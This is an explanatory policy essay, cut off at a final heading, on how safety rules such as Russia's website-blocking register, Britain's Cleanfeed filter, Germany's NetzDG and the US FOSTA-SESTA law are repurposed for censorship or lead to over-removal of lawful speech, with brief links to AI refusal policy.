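# How safety rules are repurposed for political censorship, and how AI safety policy can resist it

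## What it means to repurpose a safety rule

A safety rule restricts a product, service or publication in order to prevent a harm. Examples include a ban on sharing child-abuse images and a duty to test an AI model for its usefulness to cyberattackers before release. The harm that officials or companies say they want to prevent is the *safety rationale*. *Repurposing* means using such a rule, or the power behind it, to pursue an aim unrelated to that harm, such as quieting political critics. This matters for AI policy because an official who can keep a dangerous model off the market may also gain some influence over what models tell their users about politics.

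A recent American case shows how hard these episodes are to interpret. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock from its App Store. The app let people report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, said it had more than a million users, Fortune (2025) reported. Apple said it removed the app because of "safety risks" that law enforcement had described to the company, according to DW. Officials had said that a gunman who fired on an ICE building in Dallas that September, killing two detainees, had used similar apps in the days before. But Attorney General Pam Bondi had already warned Aaron in July, saying on Fox News that he "better watch out", as The National's *Apple pulls ICEBlock from App Store after pressure from US authorities* (2025) reported.

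These facts are consistent with officials sincerely fearing for agents' lives, and also with officials wanting to be rid of an irritating app. In a later case over a different app, Eyes Up, which collects videos of ICE operations, a judge found that the government's demands to remove it probably violated the First Amendment, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). The government accepted a permanent injunction in November 2026, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by the free-speech group FIRE, whose lawyers brought the suit. Even so, officials can violate the Constitution while sincerely believing in the danger they describe.

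Apple acted here as a *gatekeeper*, meaning a private company (such as an app store or a card network) whose refusal can keep a product or speaker from the public. Lawyers call it *jawboning* when officials informally press a private company to suppress someone else's speech. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In AI, a *refusal* occurs when a model declines to answer or to produce what a user asked for, so whoever decides what a model must refuse has a say in what its users can learn. *De facto licensing* exists where developers need the government's approval to release a model even though no law requires a licence.

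### Three routes

Someone can use a safety rule to suppress lawful speech by lying about their reason for applying it. A *pretext* is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision. For example, a mayor who wants a newspaper closed might send in the fire inspector, citing fire safety.

Officials can repurpose a safety rule without anyone lying. A legislature creates a power to block websites that carry child-abuse images, and everyone who votes for it sincerely supports that aim. Some years later, another legislature adds "extremism" to the list of grounds for blocking, and then calls to join unauthorised protests. The later officials may announce their new aim openly. Their job is easier because the blocking equipment and legal procedure already exist, so they only need to extend the list.

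Sometimes a company deletes lawful material that nobody in government wants removed, because it fears liability or the loss of a service. This is called *over-removal*. For example, US websites shut whole sections after Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 law against online sex trafficking. Over-removal is not strictly repurposing, because nobody is pursuing an unrelated aim, but it may look the same to the person whose post disappears.

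The three routes can operate together. An official who knows how nervous companies are can leave a rule vague and let them do the deleting. But evidence for one route is not evidence for another, and people arguing about censorship often confuse them. If a platform removed many lawful posts under a statute, that shows over-removal, but not that the statute's sponsors wanted those posts removed.

### Five signs of pretext

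Officials rarely confess to a pretext, so outsiders have to infer it. Five signs help:

1. The measure fits the stated harm badly.
2. Officials leave equal risks alone.
3. Officials state another motive.
4. The target is in a dispute with the decision-maker.
5. Officials withhold the evidence.

None of these proves anything by itself. The best illustration of why is the US Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The case concerned neither safety nor speech, but the judges saw far more of the government's internal papers than they usually do.

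In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the answers to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. Opponents sued, and the government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and showed no sign of considering voting rights at the time. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration-court office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Commerce staff then thought of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which took an interest only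 after Ross had personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff supplied much of the Justice Department's letter requesting the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the explanation. It concluded that the sole stated reason seemed contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief in the case, the administration then announced that it would print the census forms without the question.

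The majority's ruling was narrow. It said a court may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced the choice. It found no single step in the process improper and did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful. It rejected the decision because the stated reason seemed to have played no real part in it. Calling a reason pretext should require the same showing, which is much harder to make than showing that the agency had other reasons too. An official who sincerely fears a harm and is also pleased to see a critic suffer has mixed motives, which are common and sometimes ugly but do not amount to pretext.

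Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, thought the evidence did not meet the standard even in this case. In his view, the papers showed at most that a minister had arrived wanting a policy and then looked for support, as ministers ordinarily do.

The ruling relied heavily on the poor fit between the department's stated reason and its conduct, since a department that badly needed data would presumably have met with the Census Bureau. But governments often write rules that fit their stated purpose badly without hiding another motive. The economist Bruce Yandle gives American examples in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Regulators required catalytic converters to cut car emissions, but the converters worked only with unleaded petrol, which was more expensive, so drivers trying to save money used leaded petrol and ruined them. Yandle argued that regulators choose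 crude, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

Selective attention to a risk is similarly ambiguous, since it may or may not be a sign of pretext. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and treated the state's neglect of comparable media as a reason to doubt its stated purpose. Four years later, in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, the Court accepted that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. In the census case, the trial court credited an allegation that the Justice Department at the time had shown little interest in enforcing the Voting Rights Act. Thomas objected that this created a standard for one administration only. His worry is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge officials' sincerity without considering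 how they treat the same harm elsewhere.

Challengers can win without a statement from an official revealing the motive. The challengers to the census question won even though the trial court concluded that Ross had acted for reasons unknown. Officials' statements may also be weak evidence of motive, because a remark may be a boast for supporters, come from one legislator among hundreds, or describe a second aim alongside a real concern.

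An earlier dispute between a government and a company matters because without one there is nothing to retaliate for. But an investigation usually causes a dispute, whether or not it is justified, so a dispute that began before the safety concern is stronger evidence of retaliation than one that grew out of it. The company also has a strong incentive to allege bad faith, and Thomas warned that a government's political opponents can easily make such allegations.

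The Commerce Department withheld evidence from its first record, and the rest came out only because people sued. Officials can have honest reasons for secrecy, however, since publishing the details of a software flaw or the name of an informant may cause the harm they want to prevent. Courts ordinarily review only the explanation and file that an agency provides, and they look beyond these only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Most people judging a claim of pretext therefore have much less evidence than the justices had in 2019.

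The majority relied on several points "considered together", but the order of events probably mattered most, because Ross wanted the citizenship question before he had the reason he gave for it. When no court has ordered the internal records disclosed, weighing the same kinds of evidence can support only a suspicion, strong or weak.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Legislation rarely has one author with one reason, so the search for the real reason behind a rule usually starts from a false assumption. Yandle's article is useful on this point, as well as for its catalogue of bad rules.

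In 1976 Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this by comparison with Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor shops one day a week. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them too, because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, the bootleggers benefit without anyone mentioning it, and the regulators get a law that is simple to administer.

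Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory is also about money, so replacing the bootlegger with an official who wants to silence a critic goes beyond his examples, but its structure still fits well enough. Sincere campaigners for a safety rule cannot vouch for the motives of everyone who supports it. A bootlegger's support also does not make the harm imaginary, since people did get drunk on Sundays.

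The theory also helps explain why such rules last. Yandle argued that a regulation born of a hard-won political bargain is hard to reform because the parties to the bargain will defend it. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist with experience of several US administrations found that the Baptist arguments that succeed can differ greatly from one administration to the next. The same self-interested backer might rely on child protection arguments in one decade and national security arguments in another.

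### Two legal yardsticks

Because motives are hard to prove, courts often look at how the rule is written instead. American judges applying the First Amendment classify speech rules by what triggers them. A ban on posts that criticise deportation raids is *viewpoint-based* because it depends on the opinion expressed. A ban on all posts about deportation raids is *content-based* but viewpoint-neutral, because it depends only on the subject. A limit on loudspeaker noise outside a detention centre is *content-neutral*. Courts almost always strike down viewpoint-based rules. Content-based rules generally face "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, with exceptions for a few old categories such as fraud and defamation. Content-neutral rules face a more lenient test.

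The current leading case is the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, citing evidence that links such therapy to depression and suicide attempts. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Eight of the nine justices agreed that it discriminated by viewpoint, since she could express support for a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to move the other way. Calling her speech a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. The Court told the lower courts to apply much stricter review. It did not need to find that Colorado's concern for minors was insincere, so a viewpoint test can stop a rule even when its makers meant well.

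Justice Elena Kagan agreed but set out a limit in a concurrence that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026) excerpts. She imagined the mirror image of Colorado's law, one that banned only therapy *affirming* a minor's identity, and said that the First Amendment would treat it identically. Swapping the favored and disfavored viewpoints in this way is a useful test for any rule. She also wrote that a viewpoint-based law itself suggests an impermissible motive, hostility to the message. She considered a law that restricts a subject without taking sides a harder question, and wrote that judges can relax when there is no "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot". However, a reader who checks only the wording will miss a neutrally worded rule that officials enforce only against their opponents.

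The other yardstick is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. It protects freedom of expression and lets governments restrict it only if they pass three tests. *Legality* requires a law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids and does not give enforcers unlimited discretion. *Legitimate aim* requires a purpose from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. *Necessity* requires that the restriction work against the threat, go no further than needed, and be proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in 2011 that a government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

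Almost any government can name an aim from that list, so a pretext will tend to pass the legitimate-aim test and have more trouble with the necessity test, where poor fit and missing evidence count against it. Enforcement of the Covenant is weak. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States ratified it in 1992 while declaring that its main provisions do not by themselves create law that American courts can apply. Both standards apply mainly to governments. Apple may drop an app for reasons that an official could not constitutionally act on, which is why jawboning appeals to officials.

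### When the charge of censorship is the pretext

A firm that dislikes the cost of a safety rule has an obvious reason to call the rule censorship. Yandle's coalition then forms against the rule, with civil-liberties groups as the Baptists and the regulated companies as the bootleggers. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, has used *Chiles* to argue against a wave of state AI bills, including bills that mandate disclosures. Its interest in the outcome does not make it insincere or wrong. A law that forced AI systems to recite officials' opinions as fact would raise a serious First Amendment problem. A duty to tell a regulator about a security breach is very different, but opponents can call either one censorship.

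People can also use the word "censorship" to sell a restriction on speech. FIRE's *All that glitters is not gold* recounts how backers of HB 20, a 2021 Texas law, marketed it as a way to stop "censorship" by large social media companies. The law limited the companies' own choices about what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

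FIRE, which litigates against many such laws, recommends ignoring a rule's label and asking whether it forces platforms to host, suppress or reshape lawful content. This is sound advice but not always easy to follow. Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, wrote in *Regulating platform risk and design* (2024) that laws about "design" or "risk mitigation" are all too often euphemisms for mandates against lawful speech, but that other design laws leave users' speech alone, and it can be hard to tell the two apart. It helps to ask what a company would have to delete to comply.

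## Blocking powers that gained political categories

A state needs mostly the same things to block any kind of website: a law that obliges internet providers to comply, an office that keeps the blocklist, and a filter that applies it. Legislators are most willing to approve these when the harm is grave and nobody will defend the material, as with images of child abuse. Russia blocked opposition news sites less than twenty months after enacting a child-protection law.

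### Russia's register

The Russian law of 28 July 2012 amended a statute on protecting children from harmful information. From 1 November, it gave Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, a central register of banned web addresses. According to *New Rules for Internet* (Richter, 2012), government agencies could list pages on child pornography, the making and distribution of drugs, and methods of suicide without a court ruling. For anything else, Roskomnadzor needed a court ruling that the material was illegal. Once Roskomnadzor sent a notice, the hosting company had 24 hours to tell the site's owner, who had another 24 hours to remove the page. If the owner did nothing, the host had to block the site. If the host also did nothing, access providers had to block the address or risk losing their licences.

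From the start, the 2012 law covered more than child protection. The Justice Ministry already kept a blacklist of "extremist" material drawn from court decisions. The new law added a central system for blocking sites and let officials act without a judge's approval on a short list of subjects. Its register could also include sites that a court had found in breach of advertising, copyright or data law.

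The Duma, Russia's lower house, added political categories to that list 17 months later. The bill had its first reading on 17 December 2013 and its last on 20 December, and it covered calls to mass disorder, "extremist" activity and unauthorised protest. The Prosecutor General or any of his 15 deputies could order a block without going to court (Richter 2014, *Blocking Internet Allowed without Court Decision*). The prosecutor writes to Roskomnadzor, which immediately instructs the hosting company and the access providers. The law took effect on 1 February 2014, and officials relied on it in at least 20 decisions that month, according to EWDN's *Russian authorities tighten screws on online media*.

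On 13 March 2014, as Russia was taking Crimea from Ukraine, the Prosecutor General asked Roskomnadzor to block Grani.ru, Ej.ru and Kasparov.ru, three sites that published criticism of the government. Officials told the press that the sites carried incitements to unlawful behaviour and unauthorised gatherings, according to AP's *Russia bans several websites critical of gov't*. The owners saw the request only after they had gone to court. The European Court of Human Rights' *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020) quotes it at length. The prosecutor objected to Ej.ru's section on the trials that followed a 2012 protest in Moscow's Bolotnaya Square, reasoning that articles presenting illegal protests as acceptable were "essentially a call for participation". The prosecutor also objected to Grani.ru's reporting on the arrest of demonstrators and to a pamphlet shown on Kasparov.ru that urged Crimeans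 not to surrender.

The judges found that the request did not identify any passage that mentioned a planned protest or invited anyone to one, and called the prosecutor's reading arbitrary. Roskomnadzor's notices listed whole domains rather than particular pages, so the owners could not restore access by deleting the offending item. The people running Kasparov's site guessed which picture was meant, replaced it and asked for the site to be unblocked, but got no reply. The government gave no reason for blocking entire sites, and the court concluded that the blocks pursued no legitimate aim. The owners also alleged that the real purpose was to suppress opposition media. The court expressed "serious concern" about this but did not find pretext, even though the stated ground fitted badly and officials had withheld the request. Officials needed no pretext to use the 2013 law against protest, because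 its text named protest openly.

Further categories followed, and none of them required a court decision before a block:

- **November 2017:** the procedure reached sites linked to "undesirable" organisations, meaning foreign or international groups that the state has banned, as Richter (2018), in *Ban of "undesirable" sites introduced*, describes.
- **March 2019:** legislators added "unreliable" information. Mchangama and Fiss (2019), in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, quote a definition that covers false reports of social significance that might endanger public order or hinder the work of banks and transport.
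- **March 2021:** a law extended blocking to campaign material that breaks election rules.
- **Summer 2022:** a few months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, legislators added false reports about the armed forces and material "discrediting" them. Prosecutors could now also suspend a media outlet for up to six months without trial, according to MMDC (2022), a Russian group that gives journalists legal help. Sites that repeated a violation faced a permanent block.

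In July 2025 Russia extended its restrictions from publishers to readers. President Vladimir Putin signed a law that penalises people for searching for "extremist" content, and another that bans advertising for VPNs, which Russians use to get round the blocks. VPN use had become widespread as the list of blocked sites grew, according to *Putin Signs Law Criminalizing Searches for Extremist Content* (2025) in The Moscow Times, whose own site is blocked.

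### Britain's child-abuse filter

BT, a large British internet provider, voluntarily adopted its Cleanfeed filter in 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, an industry-funded charity, supplied the list of pages to block. McIntyre (2011) reports in *Newzbin2* that a BT director said at the time that the company "would simply cancel the project" if pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to sue BT.

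Film studios chose BT when they sought an order to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. An industry representative said they picked BT because it was the largest provider and already had the Cleanfeed filter. On 28 July 2011 Mr Justice Arnold, a High Court judge in London, ruled for the studios. He considered the order clear and precise because it merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was technically feasible and did not argue that the cost was excessive. McIntyre, an Irish specialist in internet law, points out that the filter also weakened BT's legal position, because a company without one could have argued that a blocking duty had no clear legal basis and that nobody could tell what it required.

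Arnold settled the details in October, ordering BT to pay for the blocking, which BT estimated would cost about £5,000 initially and £100 for each later notification. He treated this as "a cost of carrying on that business" (quoted in MarkJ, 2011, *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy*). BT could comply by using Cleanfeed. Under the terms in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), it needed the studios' written consent even to suspend the filter temporarily, which largely ruled out its plan to cancel the project if others tried to use it.

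The UK Supreme Court reversed the rule on who pays for blocking in 2018, in a case about counterfeit goods. CMS Law-Now's *Supreme Court shifts the cost burden for blocking orders* (2018) explains that an innocent provider is now normally entitled to recover the cost from the rights-holder. Charging whoever requests a block is a sensible check on the expansion of blocking, but £100 a notification will not deter a film studio.

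Cleanfeed is good evidence that an existing filter makes the next use easier, but weak evidence about political censorship. The new use was copyright enforcement, and it had legal limits that did not bind Russian prosecutors. A judge heard both sides before BT blocked anything, the order covered one site and the addresses that mainly served to reach it, and either side could return to court if circumstances changed.

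### Counting Germany's imitators

A blocking power can also spread between countries, because other governments can cite a respected democracy's law to justify their own. The usual example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG). It required social networks with more than two million registered users to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts within seven days, or face fines of up to €50 million.

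In 2019, Jacob Mchangama, a Danish free-speech lawyer, and Fiss found that at least 13 countries, plus the European Union, had adopted or proposed laws "broadly similar" to Germany's. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) put the total at 25 countries plus the EU, and described the additions as following the German template "whether by conscious policy or not".

The criterion is loose. The count includes bills that never passed, an Egyptian law that set no deadline for platforms to remove anything, and Kenyan guidelines on political messages that came into force in July 2017, months before NetzDG did. But Mchangama and Alkiviadou separate the 26 cases by strength of evidence. Fourteen referred to NetzDG in the law, its supporting documents or official statements. Two had an indirect link, for example through another country's law that had relied on NetzDG, and ten had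 no link beyond similarity.

Even a direct reference to NetzDG does not show that the German law caused the foreign one. Malaysia's communications minister defended a 2018 law by saying that Germany had its own "anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not specifically cover fake news. He was probably seeking legitimacy more than a design to copy. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of these governments already had draconian rules and could have tightened them anyway. EFF, the American digital-rights group, writes that the censoring tendencies of Turkey, Russia, Venezuela, Singapore and the Philippines "long predate NetzDG", though it still blames the law for lending them legitimacy. Russia's blocking register, for example, was almost five years old when members of Putin's party introduced a bill citing NetzDG in July 2017. The studies support only the modest claim that several governments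 used NetzDG to justify their own laws.

Some of the imitations also failed. Malaysia's parliament repealed its law in 2019 after a change of government. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down much of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts. The Council objected that companies would have to decide whether posts were legal without a judge, in too little time and under threat of heavy penalties.

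### Volokh's mechanisms

The American law professor Eugene Volokh takes slippery-slope arguments seriously, though people who predict this kind of spread often hear that such arguments are fallacies. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) analyzes how these arguments work, and defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that *other people* will bring about B, which you oppose. A clear logical line between A and B does not protect you from B if those other people are unlikely to stop at it.

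His running example is whether registering guns (A) makes confiscating them (B) more likely. The table lists the main mechanisms and the most similar case above for each.

| Mechanism | How A makes B more likely | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | A creates tools that B needs | Russia's 2013 law used the same regulator and providers as the 2012 law; the studios used Cleanfeed |
| Legal trigger | A brings another legal rule into play that makes B easier | With Cleanfeed running, BT could not say its duties were unclear |
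| Enforcement need | People evade A, and B closes the gap | Russia's 2025 ban on VPN advertising |
| Small-change tolerance | Each addition seems too minor to fight | Russia's amendments of 2017, 2019 and 2021 |
| Attitude-altering | A changes what people think acceptable | Governments citing NetzDG |
| Political power | A weakens the people who would resist B | Blocking opposition sites in 2014, before the later laws |
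| Political momentum | Winning A makes B's supporters look stronger | No clear match |

Some of these matches are much stronger than others. Cost-lowering has the best support, because the studios gave it as their reason for suing BT and the judge relied on it. Enforcement need is nearly as well supported, since the VPN law responded to a habit that the blocks had created. Confirming small-change tolerance or altered attitudes would require knowing what legislators and voters were thinking, which the sequence of laws alone doesn't show. Political power is a weaker match, because losing three websites was a small part of what happened to the Russian opposition.

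Russia also fits Volokh's definition awkwardly. Volokh worries about well-meaning people who support A and then lose control of what others do with it, but Putin signed both the 2012 and the 2013 laws. If a government wants B from the beginning and has the votes, A may be just a first step, and refusing to pass it might have delayed B by only a few months. Volokh partly answers this by noting that once B is law, it is easy to assume it was always going to happen. Both points seem partly right, and we cannot tell from the published laws how much weight each deserves.

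Volokh found only two mechanisms fairly plausible in the gun example, the two at the top of the table, and he notes that a first step can sometimes make the second less likely. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls small-change tolerance a plausible mechanism but "far from a certain one".

### Powers that stayed narrow or shrank

This section covers Russia and Cleanfeed because their blocking expanded to new uses. Blocklists that never expanded are rarely written about, so a collection of notorious cases will make expansion look inevitable. The NetzDG counts have the same weakness because they include governments that copied the law but not those that considered it and declined. A proper test would follow every blocking power from the day it began. Without one, we can at least look for powers that did not expand.

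The Internet Watch Foundation never took on terrorism, although the British government's counter-terrorism strategy raised the idea in June 2011 of widening its work to "violent and unlawful" content (MarkJ, 2011, *UK Government Seeking to Expand Website Blocking Remit Through IWF*). It did have one category besides child sexual abuse, criminally obscene adult material, but for that it could only send takedown notices to hosts in the UK and had no part in blocking. The public sent it 3,320 such reports in a year, and the material was not hosted in the UK (Internet Watch Foundation, 2013). Later in 2013 Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor whom the Foundation had asked for a human rights audit, advised it to drop the category because he thought a body outside law enforcement was badly placed to decide what was illegal (Melon Farmers, 2013, *IWF Watch*). The Foundation has since done so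 and now deals only with the sexual abuse of children.

The Foundation's remit probably stayed small for several reasons. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever posts it and whatever the caption, so analysts don't have to judge the poster's politics, but whether a violent video is propaganda or journalism depends on who is using it and why. The Foundation is also funded by internet companies, which would have to carry out any extra blocking. And the government didn't need the Foundation to handle terrorist material, because the police had set up their own unit for it.

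The Foundation's list stayed narrow, but the studios didn't need the Foundation because they could get a court order against the filter. Limiting who may add to a list is not enough if someone else can make the filter use a second list.

American controls on encryption became narrower. In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, on the grounds that foreign enemies could use it to hide their communications. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that the program needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2-1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, because officials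 had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a proper review in court. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the rules, let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government.

*Bernstein* alone doesn't explain why the government loosened its encryption rules. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the new rules came out before the rehearing. American software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors sold equally strong encryption, which made the controls costly and not very useful. By the time the government gave way, it had therefore lost much of its security argument and was facing a rich industry as well as a graduate student. It kept the export-control system, which officials have since used to write rules for AI models.

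The defects American judges found in 1999 were similar to those European judges found in Russia's law in 2020. Officials had wide discretion, and courts could not effectively review their decisions. The American government changed its rules while the case was still pending. After losing in Strasbourg, Russia expanded its grounds for blocking to include election material in 2021 and criticism of its army in 2022.

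## FOSTA-SESTA and the removal of lawful speech

Craigslist, a large American site for classified ads, deleted all its personal ads in March 2018, two days after Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, the law against online sex trafficking. Craigslist named the law as its reason. Russian prosecutors pick the websites they want blocked, but nobody in the US government had picked these ads for removal. The law, named after the House and Senate bills it combined, changed who could sue or prosecute a website over what its users post.

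### What websites risked before 2018

If a newspaper prints a libellous letter, the person it libels can sue the newspaper. In 1996 Congress gave websites more protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service cannot be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts there. If a Craigslist user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Craigslist.

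Section 230 also protects companies that delete material, and its heading in the US Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. One clause shields a company that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. A website could therefore usually leave a post up or take it down without being held liable.

Section 230 never protected websites from federal criminal charges or copyright claims, but it did stop most private lawsuits and many state prosecutions over users' posts. In 2003, Congress gave survivors of sex trafficking a right to sue. Some then sued online classified-ad publishers that had allegedly helped their traffickers avoid detection, and lost because courts held the publishers immune, as Judge Millett recounts in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023), the ruling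 on a challenge to the 2018 law.

### What Congress changed

US law defines sex trafficking as using force, fraud or coercion to make an adult sell sex, or causing anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means. Prostitution is illegal in every state except Nevada, but an adult who sells sex by choice is not a trafficking victim.

The *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018) covers consensual prostitution as well as trafficking, despite its title. It made it a federal crime to own, manage or operate an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person", punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to trafficking. Neither the basic offence nor the five-person version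 requires coercion. Operators can raise as a defence that they aimed the service at a place where promoting prostitution is legal, but they have to prove it.

The Act also made three exceptions to Section 230:

- Trafficking survivors can sue a website whose own conduct violates the federal trafficking statute.
- States can prosecute a website for conduct that violates that statute.
- States can prosecute a website for conduct that violates the new prostitution offence, if promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the website targeted.

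These exceptions applied even to conduct from before the Act. Congress kept the clause protecting good-faith deletion fully in force, so the Act exposed companies to more lawsuits and prosecutions for leaving a post up, but not for deleting one.

The wording worried people because "facilitate" ordinarily means "make easier". A web page that helps sex workers recognise violent clients makes their work safer and arguably easier. The operator of one small site, whom lawyers quoted to the appeals court, complained that "'or facilitate' is ill-defined".

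### Why deletion pays

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect lawful posts. Suppose a post earns a website 50 cents in advertising and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lawsuit or prosecution that costs 10 million dollars. The expected legal cost is 10 dollars, so the website is better off on average deleting the post, even though 999,999 out of every million such posts would never have caused trouble. Keeping the post is profitable on average only if the risk is below one in 20 million.

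Checking each post doesn't solve the problem. If a reviewer earns 30 dollars an hour and takes two minutes per post, each check costs a dollar, twice what the post earns. The cheapest policy is to close the whole section. A post may be worth a lot to the person who wrote it, but the website doesn't earn any of that value.

The result depends on what a post earns. An escort site that charges 20 dollars for an ad would keep the ad up at the same level of risk. A rule like this therefore pushes out general websites, where talk about sex is a sideline, before businesses that depend on selling sex. Companies also can't know the odds, and an owner can't offset a prison sentence with earnings from other posts, so fear may lead them to remove more than the arithmetic suggests. Some companies, though, will accept a loss to keep their users. An AI developer that was liable for its model's answers would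 face a similar calculation about refusals, because one answer earns very little.

### What the companies removed

In the clearest case, Craigslist dropped every category of personal ad, including the non-sexual ones. It also removed its "therapeutic services" section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had advertised. Koszyk said he lost revenue and many clients as a result.

*440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (Majic, Ditmore and Li, 2024) reports that Reddit banned four forums that sex workers used. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* reports that Google and Microsoft also closed certain services. Critics also blame FOSTA-SESTA for later decisions, such as Tumblr's ban on adult content in December 2018 and eBay's ban on sexually oriented material in 2021. The link gets weaker with time, since a company can have many reasons to change its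 rules over three years.

Some people and organisations removed their own speech. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sex workers' health and safety, censored information it feared someone might read as promoting sex work. An organisation with the activist Alex Andrews on its board cancelled a tool that would have let sex workers report violent clients. The Internet Archive feared prosecution over web pages it had already preserved.

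Many of the removed ads offered prostitution, which is illegal in almost all of the country, so not every deletion was a loss of lawful speech. But people looking for a date or a chess partner were breaking no law, and neither was Koszyk.

### Backpage and the accountability report

Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling sex, on 6 April 2018, and President Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA five days later. Most of the law's effects are very hard to measure because changes that spring could have come from either event. The evidence on Craigslist doesn't have this problem, because Craigslist closed its personals section two weeks before the seizure.

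The Act required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report after three years on lawsuits and on compensation for victims. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) also examined how prosecutors had dealt with these websites since 2014. GAO staff searched court records and Justice Department press releases and interviewed officials and outside experts. The department emailed every US Attorney's office to ask about cases. A GAO investigator visited the sites still in business and classified 27 of them.

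They found at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled such sites between 2014 and 2020. Prosecutors had relied mainly on racketeering and money-laundering laws that existed before 2018, including in the Backpage cases, and had used the Act's aggravated offence once, in June 2020, against the owner of a site called cityxguide.com. By March 2021 no court had ordered restitution for victims under that offence. One person had sued for $26 million in damages under it, and the court had dismissed the case.

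Prosecutors have used the law at least twice, not once as critics often say. GAO's count left out a June 2019 case because it involved only the basic offence, and the judge acquitted the defendant on that charge without sending it to the jury. The count also stopped in March 2021. Seven years after the Act passed, Lane and Olanrewaju, in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, wrote that "nothing appears to have changed" since the count. They work with Fight for the Future, which opposes the law, and gave no newer figures, so the number of prosecutions since March 2021 remains uncertain.

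Officials told GAO that the number was low because the law was new and could not punish conduct from before April 2018, and because the older charges were working well.

GAO also found that the trade had scattered. Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe, to escape American prosecutors, and no single site replaced Backpage. Police had known Backpage well, and it had generally answered their legal requests. Foreign sites may ignore them, and formal help from another government can take months or years. The FBI wrote in 2019 that the takedown of Backpage had significantly reduced its ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers. That criticism is about the takedown more than the Act, and GAO said it could not attribute the changes in the market to one or the other.

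Craigslist had similarly closed its "adult" section in 2010, after seventeen state attorneys general pressed it over prostitution and trafficking. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

### The supporters' case

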